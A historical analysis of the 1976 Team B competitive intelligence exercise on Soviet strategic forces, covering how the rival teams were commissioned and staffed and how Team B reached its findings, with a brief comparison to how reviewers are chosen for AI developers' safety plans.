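# The 1976 Team B Exercise and the Choice of Reviewers for AI Safety Plans

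## The Soviet estimates and the demand for an outside team

The Team B exercise was a competition in intelligence analysis that the US government ran in 1976. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, gave three teams of outside experts the classified data behind the government's yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces and let them write rival assessments. Two teams worked on technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed what Soviet leaders wanted their nuclear forces for, and is the one now known as Team B. Team A was the agencies' own analysts. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a body of private citizens, had pressed for the competition because its members thought the official estimates too comforting. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning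 Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), approved of outside review in principle but found that the make-up of Pipes's team had determined the outcome in advance. The same problem can arise whenever outsiders are appointed to judge a disputed danger, including when reviewers are chosen for the plans in which AI developers describe the dangers of their own systems.

### What a National Intelligence Estimate is

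A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment. In the 1970s the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and presided over the other agencies, issued each NIE on his own authority. Analysts from the CIA, the State Department, the Defense Department and the armed services drafted it together, and the agencies' chiefs, sitting as the United States Intelligence Board, reviewed it. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* lists the participants year by year in its source notes. The National Security Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission also took part in the 1974 estimate of Soviet forces, while the FBI and the Treasury abstained.

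An agency that disagreed could dissent from all or part of an estimate, and the text included its dissent and named the office behind it. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), for example, most of the agencies held that the Soviet Union's ability to strike the United States lay mainly in bombers and submarine-launched missiles, and that its force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) was still small. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating that the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and would have 100 a year later and 250 by mid-1963.

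The estimate at the centre of the 1976 dispute was NIE 11-3/8, *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict*, which looked about ten years ahead. George Anderson (1975), then chairman of PFIAB, wrote in *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)* that the Defense Department used it to plan forces and research, Congress drew on it in budget hearings, and American negotiators based their arms control positions on it. Senator Gary Hart, in his separate views to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report, thought it could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. Officials who supported or opposed a weapon therefore had a strong interest in the estimate's wording.

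### From the missile gap to Wohlstetter's count

The agencies had made one famous mistake by overestimating Soviet strength. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans came to believe that it was building a large lead in such missiles, the "missile gap". In 1959 the agencies projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. By September 1961, after satellite photographs had come in, they put the number at no more than 25, according to the encyclopedia entry *Missile gap*. In an internal history, the CIA (1975) credits the estimates of late 1959 with a realistic date for the first Soviet deployment and with counting launchers, which mattered more militarily than the total number of missiles. In the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, its staff maintained that the estimates had contributed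 to the crisis but had not caused it, and that the Soviet surge in rocketry had affected estimators, politicians and the public alike. The agency was judging its own work, but Sputnik certainly alarmed people who had never seen an estimate.

By the early 1970s, many writers on arms control had concluded from the episode that the United States always overestimates Soviet forces, builds against the inflated threat, and so drives an arms race with itself. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, tested the first claim. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet deployments, made by US Defense Secretaries between 1962 and 1971, with what the Soviet Union had in service by the date each prediction was for. Most of the predictions were ranges.

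| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Middle of range above the actual number | High end above the actual number | Average middle of range, as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.77 |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | – |

These figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because each total includes launchers that already existed, or that Soviet crews had started building, when the Secretary spoke. Wohlstetter therefore worked out how much new building each prediction implied. The Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs as the middle of the range had allowed for, and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles. He also argued that the missile gap had been an overestimate of ICBMs only. In the same years the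 United States had badly underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out.

He argued that the forecasters were attributing their own doctrine to Soviet planners. Many American strategists held that a couple of hundred missiles, enough to destroy the enemy's cities, would deter any attack, and they supposed that Soviet planners thought so too. When the Soviet force passed 200 missiles, they expected it to stop short of the American total, and when it passed that total, they said Moscow wanted only equality. In his view, this assumption led them to revise their forecasts too little after each new count of launchers.

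Wohlstetter took his 51 predictions from the Secretaries' annual public case for the defence budget (the "posture statement", with its classified version), not from NIEs. Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, blurs this distinction by describing the data as intelligence reports. Wohlstetter connected the predictions to the NIEs through an assurance from the Secretary that the high end of the Secretary's own range was above the highest figure in the national estimates. If that was true, the NIEs' high figures also exceeded the actual number at most nine times in 51. The predictions are far from independent, since they cover four kinds of weapon in a single decade, and a Secretary who misjudged Soviet intentions once would repeat the error every year. They do refute the claim that the United States *invariably* overestimated. Wohlstetter claimed no more than that,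 and warned against swinging to the opposite extreme.

His article became part of a wider quarrel over détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow. Its best-known critic, the former defence official Paul C. Warnke, argued that a lead in nuclear weapons gave neither side any advantage, so it hardly mattered who was ahead. He did not dispute the figures. Whether the NIEs themselves had been too low is a separate question, and a count of posture statements is not enough evidence to settle it.

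### PFIAB's proposal of August 1975

PFIAB advised the President on intelligence and had no part in writing estimates. Its members in 1975 included Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera; Robert Galvin, the head of Motorola; George Shultz, then president of the engineering firm Bechtel; and two weapons physicists, Edward Teller and John Foster. The whole board approved a letter about the 1974 estimate, and Anderson, the chairman and a retired admiral, handed it to President Ford on 8 August 1975.

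In that estimate the agencies judged it extremely unlikely that within ten years the Soviet leaders would think they could strike first and escape devastating retaliation. Anderson called the document seriously misleading and complained of "a sense of complacency unsupported by the facts". His main example was the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, on which the survival of America's land-based Minuteman missiles depended. He wrote that the data were inconclusive and that the analysts had averaged the best and worst cases when the evidence fitted either. A more threatening figure than theirs would have meant almost ten times the explosive effect on the target. He also objected to their confidence that American missile submarines would stay safe from detection until 1985. He had no proof of a Soviet method for finding the submarines, but argued that intelligence might take a very long time to discover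 one. That is a fair reason for modesty about a ten-year forecast, but it is a weaker argument than his first because it applies equally to any weapon that nobody has yet seen.

Wohlstetter's complaint was about the number of missiles and bombers, whereas the board was worried about missile accuracy and submarine detection. Foster later told the estimators that the numbers were not at issue. A record of undercounting might cast doubt on the agencies' general judgment, but it could not show whether they had overestimated or underestimated accuracy.

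The letter's remedies were more even-handed than its criticism. Anderson asked for separate, competing analyses of the questions that mattered most to policy. He also suggested that the agencies make their best cases for and against the view that the country faced a serious problem. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), Foster proposed at the meeting that the intelligence community itself set up two teams. Ford doubted that competing judgments could come from inside. Henry Kissinger, Secretary of State and national security adviser, replied that nobody outside knew enough, and Land answered that some outsiders had had access to the secrets for years. Kissinger sympathized with the complaint because he found that the agencies tended to waffle over disputes instead of sharpening them, but he expected a standing demand for two views to become a ritual. Ford ended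 the discussion by asking for a draft directive.

### Colby's delay and Bush's consent

In September, William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, received a directive calling for an independent group of government and private analysts to write its own estimate on ICBM accuracy and anti-submarine warfare. Colby (1975), in *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process*, replied to Ford on 21 November with the unanimous backing of the Intelligence Board. He found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could do more thorough work than agencies with a permanent research programme and outside consultants. He granted that such a group could draw up a sharp set of scenarios, but wrote that an intelligence service must both warn of what the Soviet Union might do and judge how likely each possibility is. He proposed that the board read the new 1975 estimate first and discuss further steps afterwards,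 which postponed the matter without refusing it. The agencies' chiefs had just spent a full day on that estimate, with adversary debate on seven critical subjects. Colby was about to lose his post and left the follow-up to his representatives or his successor's.

PFIAB met the estimators on 4 December. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Foster and Teller interrupted the briefing when it reached missile accuracy, and the briefer never finished. Teller thought one passage conveyed too little anxiety. Leo Cherne, the board member who would soon succeed Anderson as chairman, could not believe that anyone would feel tranquil after reading the new estimate, and Galvin privately called the estimate an excellent job. The board was therefore more divided than its unanimous letter suggests.

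Foster wanted the worst case and the best case that the data would support. George Carver, who oversaw the estimates for the Director, replied that he could not give a policymaker only the two extremes. Cherne sided with the physicists on this point, arguing that with nuclear weapons an optimistic error could do so much harm that the reader needed both extremes. Both sides were partly right. A government may sensibly prepare for an unlikely disaster if the harm would be great enough, but it cannot prepare for everything, and it needs some idea of the odds to decide which disasters to prepare for.

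A committee of Galvin, Foster and Teller kept studying the estimates, and in April 1976 PFIAB proposed the experiment again. Carver gave his reaction in the CIA's *PFIAB Study* (1976), a memorandum to two colleagues. He suspected that some board members wanted outsiders involved so that the estimates would include every worst case, which could then be used to argue for larger budgets. He wrote that a decision-maker given such a list without probabilities would be "at the mercy of technical shamans". Still, he advised against looking defensive, thought several of the board's proposals were well worth trying, and hoped to work out some harmless experiments with Galvin in private.

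He and Galvin met in Chicago on 12 May. Two weeks later Carver drafted the letter in which the board would set out the terms for three rival teams, and asked Bush, who had replaced Colby, for permission to send it. Bush wrote on the note, "[L]et her fly!! OK." The letter was published as Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, so the CIA largely wrote the formal request it received from the board. There was also political pressure. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents on the period, Ronald Reagan was challenging Ford for the Republican nomination that year, charging that détente had let the country fall behind. It is hard to tell how much this influenced Bush. The reasons Carver gave were bureaucratic, such as showing that the new Director was responsive to the board.

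Hart later called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence as a whole did not go that far, and considered the board's wish for outside criticism legitimate. The correspondence gives some support to both views. PFIAB started from a disagreement with the agencies' conclusions, and Teller judged the text by how much anxiety it conveyed. But Anderson's letter had also asked for the strongest case *against* alarm, and nobody formed a rival team to make it.

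### Priors, stacking and safety plans

A reviewer's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence under review. Foster told the estimators that the data on Soviet accuracy supported two conclusions, that the United States had a serious problem and that it had none. When data fit both conclusions, readers will tend to keep the view they came with. *Stacking* means choosing reviewers so that one range of priors dominates. Ford's meeting with the board in August 1975 offers a small example. Teller asked how to get alternative evaluations, and suggested giving the job to an experienced man like Foster, who had just told the President that the existing estimate was misleading. Teller may simply have been thinking of competence, but stacking can be unintentional.

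A *safety plan* is an AI developer's written account of the dangers of a model or programme and how the developer will address them. In this report, an *alarmist* is a reviewer who starts out thinking serious harm from advanced AI is far more likely than most informed people do, and a *booster* is one who starts out thinking it far less likely. Neither term implies a judgment.

Reviewers of a safety plan are in much the same position as the readers of NIE 11-3/8. The evidence is incomplete, since tests sample only some of what a system might do and the worst outcomes have not happened. The developer keeps much of the evidence secret for commercial and security reasons. Some experts think a catastrophe from advanced AI is likely and others think it is close to impossible, and a few test results will not bring them to agreement. A panel's verdict may therefore depend heavily on which experts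 the developer or the government appoints.

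## How the 1976 teams were commissioned and chosen

Carver called the letter he drafted for Leo Cherne "the PFIAB Treaty". It contained twelve ground rules, most of them about how the rival teams and the government's estimators would exchange papers and argue. Only rule 4 covered who would sit on the teams, and it included nothing about their opinions. Yet in December 1976 Pipes's team reported that its members had been chosen partly for their gloomier view of the Soviet threat. Someone added that criterion between May and December. Bush, his staff, PFIAB and Pipes all had a chance to introduce or block it.

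### Carver's objection to worst cases

Carver's fears help explain the rules. On 29 April, according to the State Department's source notes, Galvin sent him a report by PFIAB's committee on the estimates. A few days later, in the memorandum to two colleagues that the CIA has since released, Carver picked out three sentences in which he thought the board had unintentionally revealed its purpose.

The committee held that it mattered less whether a technical judgment was correct than whether the estimate showed a busy decision-maker the range of possible threats. It listed support for congressional budget proceedings among the four purposes of an estimate, and it proposed judging estimates by whether they prompted policymakers to face hard decisions in time.

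Carver suspected from these sentences that the board wanted every worst case set out without probabilities. He granted that hedging against all of them might be defensible for a country with infinite resources, but the United States' resources were limited.

The first sentence can be read more charitably. Nobody can check a ten-year forecast when it is written, so an honest range may well be more useful to a reader than a single best guess. Foster had also asked the estimators in December for the best case as well as the worst, so "every worst case" overstates what at least one member of the committee wanted. The remarks about budgets are harder to excuse. The committee had also complained that an estimate could cause trouble in congressional hearings for Defense officials whose programmes rested on a different view of the threat. An intelligence officer had good reason to resent that, since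 the committee was treating an estimate's effect on a budget as a test of its quality.

He urged his colleagues not to circulate the committee's paper because he found much of its language outrageous. He planned to separate the board's concrete proposals from the philosophy behind them, and the letter he drafted three weeks later reads like an attempt to do so.

### The twelve rules

Cherne wrote in the letter that the experiment was meant to generate possible alternative descriptions, explanations and judgments of what the Soviets were doing and wanted, based on fragmentary evidence. He did not specify whether the alternatives should be more pessimistic or more optimistic than the official view.

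The intelligence agencies, as the "A Team", were to write the 1976 estimate in the usual way and present their uncertainties and internal disagreements clearly (rules 1 and 2). The A Team already included a range of opinions. Senator Hart pointed out in his separate views to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report that the Defense Department had more people on the team than either the CIA or the State Department.

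Bush would then pick three issues, in consultation with the President's national security adviser (rule 3). The letter proposed the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, defence against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives, and all three went forward. The directive Colby received in September 1975 had named accuracy and anti-submarine warfare. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, his account of the affair in the magazine *Commentary*, gives a likely reason for the change. Colby had tried to appease the board with an in-house review, by serving and recently retired CIA staff, of the agency's record on air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Lionel Olmer, who worked for the board, later recalled the review as so damning that Bush had no option but to accept rival teams. Olmer was hardly neutral, but if he was right, the CIA's own people had conceded much of the board's case before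 any outsider saw the data.

Adding Soviet objectives to the list gave outsiders a different kind of question to answer. More test data can narrow the estimated range of a missile's accuracy. But analysts had to infer what Soviet leaders wanted their missiles for from military writings, past conduct and the weapons themselves, and two careful people could interpret all of that evidence differently. Pipes wrote that the CIA had little difficulty staffing the two technical teams but much more difficulty staffing his, because the work required political judgment as well as technical knowledge.

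Under rule 4, Bush would choose a B Team for each issue in consultation with the board's committee. Members could come from inside or outside the government. They needed expert knowledge of the subject and a security clearance, and they could not take part in producing the estimate.

Rules 5 to 9 governed the contest. Each B Team would work separately from the A Team, with access to everything the government knew on its issue, and finish its draft at the same time. The sides would then exchange drafts and meet. The letter repeats "not" to stress that the meeting should avoid compromise and consensus. The meeting was meant to make each side defend its evidence before people who knew the technical details equally well. Afterwards each side could revise its draft as much or as little as it liked, and would write comments on the other's.

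The whole package would then go to the National Foreign Intelligence Board, where the heads of the intelligence agencies, chaired by Bush, would also discuss it without seeking agreement (rule 10). Bush would issue the estimate as usual. Selected readers would receive it with a separate volume containing the B Team reports, the A Team's analysis of the same issues, and the comments from both sides (rule 11). Finally, the national security adviser would appoint a panel of senior civilian and military users of the estimates to review the experiment (rule 12).

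The ban on consensus answered Kissinger's complaint about waffling, but it meant that someone outside the two teams had to settle their disputes. Courtroom advocates can each argue one side as hard as they like because a judge will weigh what they say and give the verdict. Carver's rules left that role to Bush, who issued the estimate, and to the panel in rule 12.

The arrangement only partly addressed Carver's worry. A President would not receive the worst cases alone, because a B Team's report would accompany an estimate that still contained the Director's judgment of what was likely. But no rule required a B Team to attach probabilities to its claims.

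### Finding a chairman

Bush had to consult a committee of four, since William Casey had recently joined Galvin, Foster and Teller. In the State Department's record of the December meeting, Foster and Teller were the harshest critics and Galvin was much friendlier. Pipes himself described the board as a whole as weighted towards "realists" who were sceptical of arms control. No rule required Bush to consult anyone who thought the estimate was about right or too gloomy.

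Pipes gives the fullest account of how the choice was made, but it needs some care. He wrote it ten years later to defend his team. He writes that the board approached President Nixon in early 1975, but Nixon had resigned the previous August. He also dates his team's first meeting to 25 August 1976, but the minutes, the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), give 18 August. He is probably more reliable about who approached whom than about when.

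By Pipes's account, the CIA ran the search, not the board. It first tried two other people, but Kissinger refused to release one, an official serving under him, and the other declined for personal reasons. Bush then chose Pipes on the recommendation of the staff who managed the estimates and with the agreement of William Hyland of the National Security Council staff. The offer reached Pipes in mid-July in London, where he was working on the Russian Civil War that summer. It came through Richard Foster, who ran a strategic studies centre at the Stanford Research Institute where Pipes had been a consultant since 1973.

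Pipes had little experience of government, and he owed most of it to Senator Henry Jackson and Jackson's assistant Dorothy Fosdick, who had taken an interest in his criticism of détente. He saw his distance from the defence world as an advantage, because he had no vested interest in its consensus. But he hesitated to take the job, fearing that he knew too little about how engineers design, test and target missiles. Richard Foster told him that people had analysed the subject in narrowly technical terms for too long and that missile specialists could join the team.

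Foster had a point, but his answer exposes a weakness in rule 4. "Expert knowledge in the subjects in question" is a more or less neutral test for missile accuracy, but for Soviet objectives someone first had to decide whether the relevant expert was a physicist, a general, a diplomat or a historian of Russia, and each profession tended towards its own view of Soviet intentions.

Before accepting, Pipes asked E. Henry Knoche, Bush's deputy, and Howard Stoertz, who was in charge of the estimate, whether his team should judge between contending views or advocate an alternative one. They told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. They do not seem to have discussed with him what he should do if he studied the data and found the estimate persuasive.

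### Where the "more somber view" came from

*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B's final report, begins with the team's mandate, which was to determine whether one could make a good case that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimators believed. If so, the team was to explain what had made the estimates unsatisfactory. The report adds that the members were "deliberately selected" from experienced analysts known for taking a "more somber view" of the threat than the intelligence agencies' consensus, but that they had tried to look at the evidence objectively.

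Team B described its task more narrowly than the earlier instructions had. Cherne had asked for alternatives, and Knoche and Stoertz had asked for a strong case if Pipes disagreed with the estimate. Team B described looking for a good case that the Soviet threat was greater than the estimate claimed. A finding that the threat was smaller would not have answered that question, because the only possible answers were that the threat was greater or that nobody could make a good case for saying so.

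The team's sentence does not identify who chose the members, but Pipes later described the selection. John Paisley, a retired CIA analyst and the agency's liaison with the team, gave him a list of candidates that the agency had drawn up. Pipes remembered them as mostly military officers and defence scientists, and did not describe their views. He chose two Air Force generals from the list and proposed nine candidates of his own. The CIA accepted seven of the nine, rejecting one for lack of a clearance and another without giving a reason.

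In 1986 he gave a different reason for his choices from the one in the report. He wrote that he had wanted more than technical specialists, because Soviet leaders did not separate nuclear weapons from conventional ones or military aims from political ones, so their nuclear forces had to be understood as part of a "grand strategy". This was partly a criterion of expertise, but it also relied on a claim about Soviet thinking that was one of the main points in dispute. Team B went on to charge the estimators with ignoring this feature of Soviet thought. A chairman who recruits on the basis of a premise is likely to choose people who will repeat it, even if each of them reasons honestly.

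Pipes recognised this mechanism when others used it. In the same article, he complained that scientists who favoured arms control had shut Teller, and everyone who thought like him, out of the President's science advisory body in 1957. He wrote that they achieved a consensus through exclusion, and that this consensus gave their advice a singular authority.

PFIAB's role is less clear. The Senate committee, which interviewed people from the board and from both sides, reported that board members helped form the three B Teams and "took an active role" in selecting their members. Pipes denied this of his own team. He wrote that he had never met a member of the board before he took the job, and that he later learned the board had never heard of him. His only conversation with Galvin was in early September, with Paisley present, when the team had already been meeting for at least two weeks.

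Both accounts may be true. The Senate's sentence covers all three teams, and Pipes could know only what board members said to him, not what they said to Bush or Carver. Rule 4 required Bush to consult the committee, so if he followed it, one would expect roughly an active role. According to Pipes, an early draft of the Senate report accused him of conspiring with the board over personnel. The Senate committee let him, Nitze and Graham comment on the draft, then went back over the record. The published version omits the accusation of conspiracy but keeps the "active role". Pipes thought the inquiry unfair, partly because a recently retired CIA officer drafted the report and relied on Paisley's testimony. Even so, the sentence deserves some weight because it stayed in the report after a hostile reading by three of the people it concerned.

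Probably nobody formally laid down the criterion for choosing the team. Most likely, the board wanted a challenge to estimates it thought complacent, CIA officials passed this on to Pipes as an invitation to argue, and Pipes picked people he expected to argue well. Bush's staff then approved the list. They had read it closely enough to refuse some names, but they did not object to Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, a Pentagon body that had long made gloomier judgments than the CIA. The CIA was therefore jointly responsible for the result, since it could have insisted on a mixed team.

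Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the criterion in his own views attached to the Senate report. He argued that the exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with the estimators. He added that a similar experiment in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good comparison because it shows that choosing critics does not always mean choosing hawks. However, an organiser in 1962 would already have had the satellite photographs and known which way the estimates had erred. In 1976 the direction of the error was still in dispute, at least for missile accuracy and Soviet intentions. Moreover, Cherne had asked in his letter for alternatives to the estimate, without assuming it had failed.

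Stoertz, who had led the A Team, replied to Pipes in a letter in *Commentary*. He credited the B Teams with some improvements in later estimates. He wrote that the agencies had since made wider use of outside consultants, but as advisers rather than competitors, and had chosen them to represent a broader range of viewpoints than the 1976 teams did.

### The members

Team B had a leader, four associates and a five-man advisory panel. The table takes their roles from the team's report and most of their backgrounds from Pipes.

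| Member | Role | Background when the team began |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Pipes | Leader | Historian of Russia at Harvard; critic of détente |
| William Van Cleave | Associate | Strategy specialist at the University of Southern California; former member of the US delegation to the first strategic arms talks with Moscow |
| Daniel Graham | Associate | Retired Army general; head of the Defense Intelligence Agency until earlier in 1976 |
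| Thomas Wolfe | Associate | Analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute; author of several works on Soviet military doctrine |
| John Vogt | Associate | Retired general; had commanded US Air Forces in Europe |
| Foy Kohler | Adviser | Former ambassador to Moscow |
| Paul Nitze | Adviser | Former Deputy Secretary of Defense; expert on arms control |
| Seymour Weiss | Adviser | Former head of the State Department's political-military bureau |
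| Jasper Welch | Adviser | Serving Air Force general; missile specialist |
| Paul Wolfowitz | Adviser | Young specialist at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |

The distinction between associates and advisers seems to have mattered little. *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, a memorandum to PFIAB's chairman, lists Nitze, Weiss and Wolfowitz as advisers, alongside Pipes, Van Cleave and Graham.

Some of the ten had clear positions before they joined. Pipes had attacked détente. Graham had led the agency that most often disagreed with the CIA by giving gloomier assessments. That same summer, Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of public figures who wanted to alert Americans to what they saw as a decline in the country's military strength. The founders delayed announcing it until after the November election, so the public could not have known of Nitze's tie to it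 when the team began work. Pipes joined the group's executive committee only in early 1977. His articles for it, which critics often cite against Team B, are therefore evidence of what he thought after the exercise.

Pipes listed the posts and expertise of Kohler, Wolfe, Vogt, Weiss, Welch and Wolfowitz but did not mention their opinions. The best evidence that they shared the gloomier view is the team's own statement that they were chosen partly because they held it. Paul Warnke, Wohlstetter's old opponent, put it more harshly in 1999. Militarist Monitor, a website critical of American hawks, quotes him in its profile *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* as saying that the panel consisted "entirely of individuals who made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". The team's statement supports "entirely", but "made careers" does not fit Wolfowitz, who was just starting his, or Pipes,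 who had spent most of his on Russian history.

Welch, who came from the CIA's own list, had a conflict of interest. He was a serving officer of the Air Force, which relied on estimates like this one when competing for money for its missiles and bombers. A person can have such a conflict without holding any strong opinion. Rule 4 barred people who were producing the estimate but not people whose service stood to gain from it.

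### The review that lapsed

The panel of senior users in rule 12 was the closest thing in the experiment to an independent judge, because its members would have used the estimates but not written either side's report. Selecting them would still have been a problem. The national security adviser would have chosen them in consultation with Bush and PFIAB, so both parties to the dispute would have had a say, and the letter again specified seniority and a mix of civilians and soldiers without mentioning views.

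By late December the experiment was behind schedule. Bush had signed the new estimate on the 21st, according to Pipes, and the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about the exercise on the 26th. The next day John Marcum of the National Security Council staff telephoned the CIA because reporters were asking about the "Pipes report". The CIA's *NSC Staff Inquiry About the "Pipes Report"* (1976), written by the official who took the call, records the reply that several steps were incomplete and the final package would probably not be ready until February. Marcum proposed that the White House decline to comment until it had reviewed the findings.

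The CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977) gives the agency's account of where the exercise stood on 12 January. The teams had met, revised their drafts and presented their views to the agencies' chiefs, and Team B had commented on the estimate. The A Team was still writing its comments on Team B, which rule 9 called for, even though the estimate and the newspaper stories were already out. Bush had not yet forwarded the package, and the national security adviser had not yet convened the panel.

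Bush left office on 20 January, when the Carter administration took over, according to the State Department's list of officials. Carter then abolished PFIAB, in May by Pipes's account. Within four months, all three parties that were to set up the panel had left or ceased to exist. In February a staff division working for the Director drafted its own assessment, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), but there the intelligence agencies were judging a critique of themselves. Neither the Senate committee nor Pipes, who went through the later inquiries one by one, mentions a review by senior users, and it almost certainly never took place.

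Congress looked into the affair instead, and the Senate committee expressly declined to judge which side's estimates of the Soviet Union were correct.

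## How Team B reached its findings

Because the panel of senior users never met, nobody in the government formally weighed Team B's case against the agencies' own. Team B's work needed that scrutiny more than most reviewers' work does, because its members had decided at the outset to argue one side. According to the CIA's minutes, they agreed at their first meeting, on 18 August 1976, to produce a "lawyer's brief". Yet in the introduction to its report, Team B promised a "responsible, non-partisan evaluation". It disclosed there that its members had started with a gloomier view than the agencies, but not that they had agreed to argue a case.

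### Twelve weeks of work

Pipes told the first meeting that PFIAB had given the team no fixed definition of its mandate, and that perhaps this was just as well. So the team itself probably worded the question at the start of its report, which was whether one could make a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimators believed.

The members also agreed that day that the estimators had treated the nuclear threat in isolation from politics, had not really asked what Moscow's global aims were, and had assumed without justification that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. All three criticisms appear in the final report. Yet the team's working library of documents was not complete until the following Monday.

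An early draft of the Senate committee's report accused the team of reaching its conclusions before it had studied the evidence, and Pipes answered that the work schedule disproved this. The minutes only partly support him. Graham had taken part in the estimates as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, so he could fairly arrive with complaints about how the agencies wrote them. But part of the team's job was to find out whether the Soviet effort was defensive.

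The members planned to discuss their first drafts on 8 September and to hear briefings from outside experts a week later. By the 8th they had papers on civil defence, command posts, the Backfire bomber, mobile missiles, anti-submarine warfare and Soviet military spending, so they had written much of Part Two before the briefings. Most of them worked part-time. Graham offered one day a week, Vogt one or two, and Wolfowitz two. Pipes was to turn the drafts into a report of 20 to 25 pages, but it grew to 55. In it, Team B conceded that twelve weeks had clearly not been enough and that the work had flaws.

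The schedule also provided for criticism. The team planned to send the draft in late September to its members and "possibly" to Wohlstetter, Teller and John Foster. Wohlstetter had argued that American forecasts were too low, and Teller and Foster sat on the PFIAB committee that Bush had to consult about who served on the teams. These three could have caught technical mistakes but were unlikely to ask whether the whole case was too gloomy. Neither the later minutes nor Pipes's account shows whether they received the draft.

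The team heard from some people who might have disagreed with it. The six experts it thanked included Sherman Kent, who had run the CIA's estimates for many years, and Richard Foster, who had recruited Pipes.

PFIAB also saw the plan. Pipes reported on 8 September that he had given Galvin a memorandum on the report's purpose and scope, and that Galvin had agreed with it. Galvin added that the team could consider whether domestic politics had put pressure on the estimators. The team's members thought this worth doing, but Pipes said they would have to handle it cautiously. The charge of political pressure appeared in the report. Galvin may only have been answering a question, but he belonged to the body that had brought the complaint against the agencies, and he was advising the supposedly independent reviewers on what they could include.

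### Mirror-imaging

Pipes was responsible for Part One of the report, which criticizes the agencies' method. He began by noting that satellites and listening posts supplied "hard" data about missiles, silos and radio signals, but very little about why Soviet leaders wanted those weapons. Judging the threat from a count of missiles requires an assumption about their purpose. Team B argued that the analysts seldom made this assumption openly, so they fell back on the idea that Soviet leaders wanted what Americans would want in their place, a habit it called "mirror-imaging".

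Like Wohlstetter before it, Team B accused American forecasters of assuming that Soviet leaders shared their doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this doctrine, neither side will attack if each can still destroy the other's society after suffering a first strike, and extra weapons beyond that point add little. Team B argued that the forecasters therefore expected Moscow to want only a deterrent, to slow its buildup once it had matched the United States, and to prefer spending the money on consumers.

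This charge is the best-documented part of the report. In an annex, Team B quoted the estimates from 1962 to 1975 year by year. In 1964 the estimators did not believe that the Soviet Union aimed to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, but by 1968 they were predicting that it would soon have more ICBM launchers. In 1969 they took Moscow's willingness to discuss arms control as a sign that it was content with something like the existing balance. Team B complained that the estimators had not seriously considered that Soviet leaders might want the talks for other reasons.

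The CIA's staff division reviewed the estimates since 1960 in a draft of February 1977 and upheld the general charge. It found that Soviet leaders had toyed with assured destruction under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s, and that the agencies could have learned this from material they already had. It rejected the charge on anti-submarine warfare and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, finding that the estimators had discussed how Soviet and American approaches differed and had reached their conclusions by analysis. The staff had reason to defend the agencies, so its agreement with much of the criticism carries more weight than its exceptions.

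Even so, Team B concluded more from this charge than it supports. If analysts assumed without evidence that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, their conclusion was unjustified, but it could still be right. Soviet leaders might have wanted mainly to deter an attack for reasons of their own, such as the memory of the German invasion. Team B needed separate evidence to show that Soviet leaders wanted more than deterrence.

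Team B also slipped into mirror-imaging, the habit it was criticising. In discussing whether the Backfire was a "strategic" bomber, able to attack the United States, it noted that the Americans classed their own FB-111 as strategic although that plane had a shorter range without refuelling. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks range settles the matter, but it uses an American classification as evidence of Soviet plans. On 8 September, commenting on the draft about anti-submarine warfare, Welch had told the others to be aware of their own tendency to mirror-image.

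### Taking doctrine at its word

Team B drew its separate evidence from "soft" data, mainly Soviet military writings and leaders' speeches. The estimators had tended to treat these as something like American campaign speeches. Team B replied that in a dictatorship the leaders' statements take the place of laws and officials throughout the country act on them, so Communist rulers could not say things at home that differed much from what they meant. In Team B's view, when these rulers told Westerners something milder in private, one could assume they were trying to influence foreign opinion.

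This rule is sensible, because what a government tells its own officials is often better evidence of its plans than what it tells a rival's diplomats. But it made it difficult for any reassuring statement to count, since most such statements reached the West through Soviet diplomats and scientists. Team B did accept one kind of contrary evidence, that Soviet leaders had argued among themselves about deterrence in Khrushchev's time. It concluded, however, that by the later 1960s the supporters of the older view, that a country could fight and win a nuclear war, had prevailed.

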